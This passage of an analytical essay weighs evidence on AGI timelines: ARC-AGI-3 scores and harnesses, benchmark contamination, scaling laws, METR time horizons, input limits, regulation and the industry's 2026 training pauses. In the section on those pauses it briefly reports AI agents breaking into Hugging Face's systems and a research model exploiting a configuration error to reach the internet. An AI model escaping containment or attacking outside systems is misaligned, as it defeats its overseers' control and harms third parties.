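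If a person finishes a level in *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1. A machine that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A very low score can therefore include levels that the machine finished slowly. A typical person would not necessarily score 100%, even though people have solved every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates 48% for the average human tester, although OpenAI has an interest in a low figure.

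| Date (2026) | Model | Best score on version 3 | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The launch figure comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the other figures come from ARC Prize. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, close to the Provider Adapter score, so the November figure was probably obtained in a similar way.

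### Why one model got two scores

The two September scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. Between actions, the model keeps the notes it chooses to write but loses the rest of its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and uses compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning.

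OpenAI had found the same effect in July. In the official harness at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move, using only a record of its actions and some brief notes, and the oldest of these were dropped as the game went on. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Memory made more difference to Astra than extra thinking did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although those scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in about two months.

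Chollet's rule seems to allow the higher score too. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The rule is sensible because a tailored harness can contain its designer's solution. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's memory settings contained no such solution. They also weaken Karpathy's objection a little, since a model with a good record of its own work can learn a great deal within one task without changing its parameters.

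### What the sceptics expected

Chollet argued in 2025 that making models bigger had stopped producing real progress and that systems had to adapt while solving a problem. He was largely right about size alone. As of March 2026, language models without added reasoning still did poorly even on version 1 of his ARC-AGI benchmark. But companies added reasoning to language models rather than replacing them, and the resulting systems beat version 2 within about sixteen months of its launch.

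*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, said that version 3 would demand new capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. Before the launch, ARC Prize also expected that machines would still need many more actions than people even when they solved a game, but it now reports that this was wrong. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said in the spring that a rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, and these results meet that standard.

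Extrapolation did better here. In July, when the best score was 7.8%, Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend continued, scores on version 3 would reach the ceiling by the end of the year. They reached it in about two months. Karpathy's forecast of a decade has most of its time left. LeCun and Marcus have usually made claims about what a kind of system can never do reliably, and a test score can hardly settle those claims.

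### What a high score proves

Scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, can mislead through contamination, when the problems or close relatives of them get into the training data. ARC Prize believes this happened with versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated the numbers in a puzzle into the colours that ARC-AGI uses, although the instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colours. A company could gain an advantage without the secret puzzles by asking a model to invent millions of similar ones, keeping the solutions that a program confirmed and training on those.

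Something similar may have helped Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This is one researcher's test and cannot show what Anthropic trained on, but the results fit what Marcus would expect.

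Faulty tests can also make scores too low. SWE-bench Verified, for years the main measure of AI programming, contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a solution counts if it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge might struggle to score much above 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score could reflect memory as much as skill. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but audited that too later in the year.

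Companies can also raise a model's score without any leak, by choosing the settings, attempt or version that scores best. OpenAI changed five published figures after it announced Astra. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it states falsehoods, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for repeating tests under new conditions until the score improves. Others told reporters that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch.

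Even a legitimate score of 100% would be limited evidence of general intelligence. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games in its benchmark have fixed rules and definite goals, and real work often has neither. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the scores do not settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the games but scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, the same as its predecessor. Cost also matters under the stricter definitions of AGI. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

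### Proofs that nobody could have leaked

Defenders of current methods reply that a model can't have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved. This is a strong reply, but only if the proof is correct and new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had actually done a useful literature search, finding already published solutions that the keeper of the list of problems didn't know about.

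Some results are better verified. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems were new, the official markers gave a Google DeepMind system 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI claimed the same score for its own model, but it chose the former medallists who graded the answers. OpenAI is also the source for the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. Some of the hundreds of AI-written manuscripts mentioned earlier have machine-checkable proofs. Anyone can run a proof checker on these, but a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the advertised theorem. The others need careful human reading.

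Acceptance by journals is another possible check. *Hurtling through 2026*, from Planned Obsolescence, revisits its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal this year. After a run of new theorems, the author thought the prediction had clearly failed, but then decided that the outcome was more ambiguous.

If even a few of the claimed proofs hold, leaked answers can't explain everything the models do. But the proofs don't refute Belova and colleagues, who already accept that models reason deeply in mathematics. ARC Prize similarly argued in March that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and a program can check exactly whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well, but much legal, managerial and medical work doesn't meet the second.

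### "Language models alone" and "no AGI"

About three quarters of the researchers polled for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Their doubts were about one method, so they don't imply that AGI won't arrive. The leading critics of that method are working on alternatives or expect others to find them. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds world models, and Chollet co-founded one that combines neural networks with program search. Marcus favours hybrid systems, and Karpathy estimated that AGI was ten years away.

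Developers also don't have to use language models alone. Astra's best results came from a model with a managed memory, and in some experiments it also wrote and ran its own search programs. Belova and colleagues propose replacing the single large model with a "society" of small specialist models, in which a coordinating program sends each part of a question to the right model. They think such a society could approach the breadth of AGI. If so, AGI could still arrive as a combination of specialist models, even if the critics are right about language models.

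## Do the measured trends answer the doubters, and what could end them?

If language models lack something essential, progress ought to slow as developers make them larger and train them for longer. Researchers have measured how models improve with size, data and compute since about 2020, and so far their results mostly don't show this slowdown. But the trends depend on inputs that can't keep growing at their present rates for many more years, so doubters can instead argue that progress will slow for lack of inputs.

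### How scaling laws work

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for a 2022 paper and arrived at

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Researchers calculate it by taking minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. No model can have a loss below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

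DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. With those numbers, the shrinking terms are 0.083 and 0.163, so the loss is about 0.25 above the floor. If DeepMind had made both the model and the data ten times larger, the excess would have fallen to about 0.12. Training would have taken about a hundred times as much compute, since compute is roughly proportional to N times D. Another hundredfold increase in compute, split the same way, would bring the excess down to about 0.06.

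So every halving of the excess takes about a hundred times more compute than the one before. Sceptics are right to call these diminishing returns. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes two years. Progress can look steady while the inputs multiply every year, but it would soon become very slow if they stopped multiplying.

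### Lower loss and general ability

In November 2026 OpenAI released unusual evidence on how loss relates to ability. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, another form of the loss, and published OpenAI's own values. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on internal OpenAI code kept out of training. Code is more predictable than ordinary text, so these values aren't comparable with Chinchilla's. OpenAI says its models below 0.8 have transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems that the company had been setting for over a year.

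If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability assigned to the right piece rose from 37% to 47%. That is a modest improvement in prediction for such a large change in what the models can do.

Ability can also improve while the loss hardly changes. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining (the initial training on text) and from the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data.

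Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. So a scaling law can predict the next model's loss fairly well, but it can't be used to calculate when a model could run an accounts department. The formula also describes text that resembles the training data, so it doesn't answer Marcus's objection about unfamiliar problems.

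### Compute, efficiency and test scores

Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. Algorithms have improved nearly as fast. In 2012 a program called AlexNet set a record at classifying images, and the compute needed to match it has since fallen about threefold a year. One newer estimate for modern models is sixfold a year. Over five years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to 243-fold and a sixfold gain to about 7,800-fold, so forecasts that look equally reasonable can differ widely. Most of these gains come from many small changes, so the trend is less likely to end because researchers fail to find one big idea.

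These figures describe what goes into the models. To measure what the models can do, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single test can compare old and new models, because old ones score near zero on hard tests and new ones score near 100% on easy tests. But models from neighbouring years take some of the same tests, so Epoch uses these overlaps to link the scales. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model at 167. GPT-5 scored 150 thirteen months earlier, and GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. Epoch estimates a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of a slowdown.

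This is evidence against the prediction that progress would have plateaued by now. It is weaker evidence that AGI is near, because a point on the index has no natural meaning and nobody knows which score would correspond to AGI. Faults in the tests used to build the index also affect its scores.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a scale that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts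 each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent usually finishes tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at the horizon length, rather than being even on each one. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

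GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May. In January METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR then corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for METR's 80% horizon.

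Horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. METR's February figures for Claude Opus 4.6, before the correction, were about 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about nine seconds. That figure is unreliable, since METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon and warns that a few broken tasks could badly distort one. But it gives some idea of how much work Karpathy's extra "nines" of reliability might still require.

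METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs enough tasks on which the model often fails. In January it raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged set "nearly saturated". When a model solves most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond them, and a few chance results can move the estimate by many hours. METR therefore can't currently tell whether the strongest models are on, above or below the trend.

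The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each task is self-contained, and a program can usually score the answer. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR also compares agents with people new to a project, such as freelancers, rather than with staff who have worked on it for years. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

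### Extending the line

If the 50% horizon doubled every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach a working month (about 167 hours) by mid-2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) by mid-2028. At the slower rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would reach them in early 2028 and early 2030. The 80% horizon would reach each length more than a year after the 50% horizon if the gap between them stayed the same.

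Anyone who reads these dates as a forecast of AGI assumes that compute and efficiency will keep multiplying, that each multiplication will keep adding as much ability as it did before, and that success at tidy software projects will carry over to negotiation, management and other work that no program can score. METR reports that an exponential fits its data for 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so the data can't show whether or where the growth will level off.

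Sarma and colleagues give compute trends and scaling laws some credit as predictors, because hardware economics are fairly regular and investors have money at stake. They also warn that forecasters have hardly any past AGI forecasts to check their methods against. Both points seem fair. The trends make a sudden halt next year unlikely, but how well they predict the 2030s depends on whether the inputs last.

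### Training data

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good public text written by people, and that language models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The supply of text is therefore the nearest limit, and it may already have begun to matter.

Under the scaling law above, an infinitely large model trained once on 300 trillion pieces would still be about 0.04 above the floor, because the data term would stop shrinking. Chinchilla was 0.25 above it, which left a lot of room for improvement before the text ran out. This calculation extends the formula well beyond the data used to fit it, but it suggests that scarce text would reduce the gains from pretraining gradually. Developers can also reuse text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well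 as training on new text.

Genewein and colleagues expect developers to replace some of the missing text with data that models generate by acting in simulations and the real world. This works where a program can discard wrong answers, but a model trained on its own unchecked work might learn to repeat its mistakes. Running out of text may therefore make progress more uneven without stopping it.

### Chips and electricity

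In 2024 Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used. That would allow the fourfold yearly growth to continue until the end of the decade. They expected electricity and chip production to limit training runs before data did, and they expected advanced packaging and fast memory to limit chip production more than making the silicon would.

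On the trends of that time, such a run would need about 6 gigawatts, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. In September 2026 Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 0.95 gigawatts. Companies would have to build sites about six times as large within four years or split one training run among several sites. Grid connections and turbines can take years to get, but AI companies can pay more for power than almost any other customer because electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre.

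If the largest training run kept doubling its power use every year after 2030, starting from 6 gigawatts, by about 2036 it would need as much electricity as the whole United States uses now, an average of about 480 gigawatts. Compute is therefore very unlikely to keep growing at today's rate into the late 2030s unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far. AGI would have to arrive before then or rely more on better algorithms.

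### Investors' money

Money may run short before electricity does. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' planned capital spending is 77% higher than last year's. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI. If the total grew 2.5-fold each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for computing hardware over the past decade, it would reach about $28 trillion in 2030, close to the annual output of the United States. That can't happen unless AI makes the economy much larger. Even if the total grew 77% a year, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030.

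The annual revenues reported in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) still add up to less than a fifth of the four companies' planned spending. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and Reuters cites only one. The comparison is crude, because data centres last for years and also serve other customers. OpenAI's revenue was a little over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, so if the reports are right, its sales are growing considerably faster than the spending. Investors still seem interested too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, but other coverage has not yet confirmed the amount.

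Ord wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum this year that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Part of his case is about reinforcement learning, the later training on problems with checkable solutions. This stage used to take a tiny share of training compute, so developers could multiply it many times while adding little to the total cost. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total budget, and the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 become much more expensive to repeat.

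The best reply to Ord is that pretraining has become productive again. The loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI systems' help with research. But the figures are OpenAI's own and cover less than a year, and Ord also doubts the shape of the curve.

If spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms would keep improving, but a gain that now takes a year would take about 1.6 years, based on estimates by Genewein and colleagues. A financial crash would do more damage, because companies might cancel data centres and dismiss researchers. But the chips already built would remain, and whoever bought them from bankrupt owners could run them cheaply.

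### War or a supply shock

One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all of those chips. A war over Taiwan could therefore cut the supply within weeks. Nobody can reliably predict when this might happen. Sarma and colleagues mention a Taiwan crisis as the kind of event governments should plan for even if they consider it improbable.

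If the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing, only algorithms would improve. If they kept improving threefold a year, progress that now takes one year would take about 2.2 years. It would probably take longer, because researchers discover better algorithms partly by running large experiments. Old chips would also fail without being replaced. Manufacturers are building factories in the United States and elsewhere, but these would need years to make up for the loss of Taiwan. A war could delay AGI by a decade if it destroyed enough of the industry. It could also persuade governments to spend far more on military AI, as earlier wars did for radar and nuclear physics.

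### Law

Governments could limit training directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for an American law that include audits, evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI systems that help build their successors. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to obey the law. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, he suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and letting the government block training or release. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 came about eleven weeks after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, so a 60-to-90-day wait would be a real constraint.

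No such law exists, and nobody can say when one might take effect. By the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, Congress had passed nothing and the White House had obtained only a voluntary accord. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies can afford the rules and small ones can't. That objection is reasonable for audits with high fixed costs, but much weaker for a rule that covers only the few companies able to train the largest models.

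Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on compute. If efficiency triples every year, then after five years a developer at the limit could do what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or measure something closer to ability. One attraction of Pachocki's proposal is that it limits loss, which is closer to ability. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. But developers measure loss on different data, and the measurement leaves out any gains made after pretraining, so a company could stay above the limit and still make its models much more capable.

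### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. It says that these tools don't exist yet and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended riskier parts of its training for several weeks after incidents of its own. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September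 3.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). About a week later, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed the training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

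OpenAI used the pause to let teams of agents attack its defences, and then closed the previously unknown ways out that they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs. More incidents and pauses are therefore quite likely. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but by November 17 ARC Prize had results for its successor.

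Amodei announced a longer delay on November 30. Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions). Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, according to UA.News, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

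*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, and it kept releasing products in September and November. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it rightly objects to treating a private change of schedule as a restraint on the industry. OpenAI has a similar complaint from inside the industry. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

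### Delay or prevention?

All of these pauses were short compared with the trends. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows about 7% in 11 days and about 30% in six weeks. Six weeks is about a third of the recent doubling time of METR's horizon. The pauses probably delayed progress by less than this, because researchers kept working on algorithms while the large runs waited. The pauses show that a company can stop and restart its most important training when it is worried enough, which some people had doubted, and that it starts again within weeks if its rivals carry on.

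They are poor evidence on whether anyone could prevent AGI, because neither company was trying to. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. OpenAI has gone further in its statements, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether control was at stake, and its promise wouldn't bind anyone else.

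In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is the most restrictive of the current proposals discussed here, and even it aims at a long delay.

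Preventing AGI permanently would require every country with enough chips to agree to limits, inspect one another's data centres and keep tightening the limits as algorithms improved. This isn't obviously impossible. Advanced chips pass through a few companies, which makes them easier to monitor than most technologies, and countries have in practice upheld a ban on cloning people in the thirty years since scientists cloned a sheep. But hardly anyone stood to make money from cloning people, whereas AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The evidence as of 2026 suggests that restraint can postpone AGI by weeks or months when companies act alone, and perhaps by years if governments agree. A government that wanted to prevent AGI altogether would have to start almost from nothing.

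## Would AGI set off a Singularity?

Even if law, shortages and technical limits only delay AGI, its arrival might not set off a Singularity. Chalmers's version of Good's argument depends on the proportionality thesis, that machines get better at designing their successors in proportion to their intelligence. Chalmers defends the thesis by arguing that a small improvement in the designer may lead to a large improvement in the design. His example is Alan Turing, whom he takes to have been only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

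In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. It can't show that the gains would stay proportionate through a long series of improvements. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater design ability. Both objections seem right, though they show that the thesis is unproved, not that it is false.

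Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He denies that machines would then keep improving themselves at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and controlled humanity's future. That claim is stronger than a prediction of very fast technological progress. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often levels off. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

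### Why growth might slow

Good ideas usually become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Thorstad notes that American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject rather than the researchers.

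A single obstacle can also hold up a whole process. Even if AI systems wrote perfect software, someone would still have to mine materials, build chip factories and generate electricity. Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times faster overnight. Physics also limits how much smaller transistors can get, since the smallest are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

His remaining objection is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear improvement. Leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

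The comparison with chess depends on the scale used to measure skill. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, points out that the usual chess rating, Elo, is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains the same number of points each year, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a given opponent grow exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

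### The condition for acceleration

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answered this kind of scepticism in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They distinguish a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one with more modest claims about growth, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. That seems right, because a burst that compressed several years of progress into one would leave little time to test each new system, even if the burst then ended. They also defend strong growth, using a mathematical model and evidence from machine learning.

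Models of this kind can track software efficiency, the amount of AI work a given amount of compute can do, instead of measuring intelligence. They assume that AI systems already do AI research as well as people. Whenever efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling is also harder to achieve. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r = 2, doubling effort doubles efficiency twice, so each doubling of efficiency takes √2, or about 1.41, times as much research as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so each doubling takes 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take about eight and a half months and the third six months. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would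 fit into about 3.4 years.

If r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last but has twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes twice as long. If the first doubling took a year, ten would take 1,023 years. At r = 1, the research needed and the number of researchers both double each time, so every doubling takes the same time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it.

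The same condition follows from a standard economic model of research by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β).

A is software efficiency, L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With human researchers, r = λ/β. Once AI systems do the research, L equals compute C multiplied by A, so

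dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β).

If compute stays fixed, growth accelerates when the exponent of A is above 1, which happens when λ > β, or equivalently r > 1. For a given r, duplicated work makes the acceleration or slowdown milder but doesn't change the threshold.

Thorstad therefore has to show that the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the supply of AI researchers. One of his own examples suggests that this need not happen. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Transistor counts doubled roughly 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. There was no explosion because the chips weren't doing the research and each new generation needed new factories.

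Thorstad can reply that r may fall as researchers use up the good ideas. This is a serious objection to the strong hypothesis, which requires r to stay above 1 while AI improves by many orders of magnitude. It matters less for the weak hypothesis, which could be true even if r stayed above 1 for only a few years.

The model also assumes that twice as many copies of an AI researcher do about twice as much research. Copies share the same blind spots, so they might miss what a group of people who disagree with each other would notice. On the other hand, a company that hires more people eventually has to accept weaker candidates, while the thousandth copy is as able as the first. If extra copies add much less research than assumed, research will speed up less than the model predicts.

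### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured r for AI systems that do research on their own, so economists estimate it from the record of human researchers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, reviews estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. All the estimates give a substantial probability that r is above 1, but Ho and Whitfill think the data are weak and the models behind them badly specified. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's central estimate for linear programming, an older optimisation method, is only just above 1.

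Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a simpler method. If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of the first divided by the growth rate of the second. They put both at threefold a year, which makes r exactly 1. But they also list quite different estimates for the growth in efficiency. Dividing each by the same growth in research effort gives very different answers:

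| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Pretraining, estimate used for r = 1 | 3-fold | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.92 |
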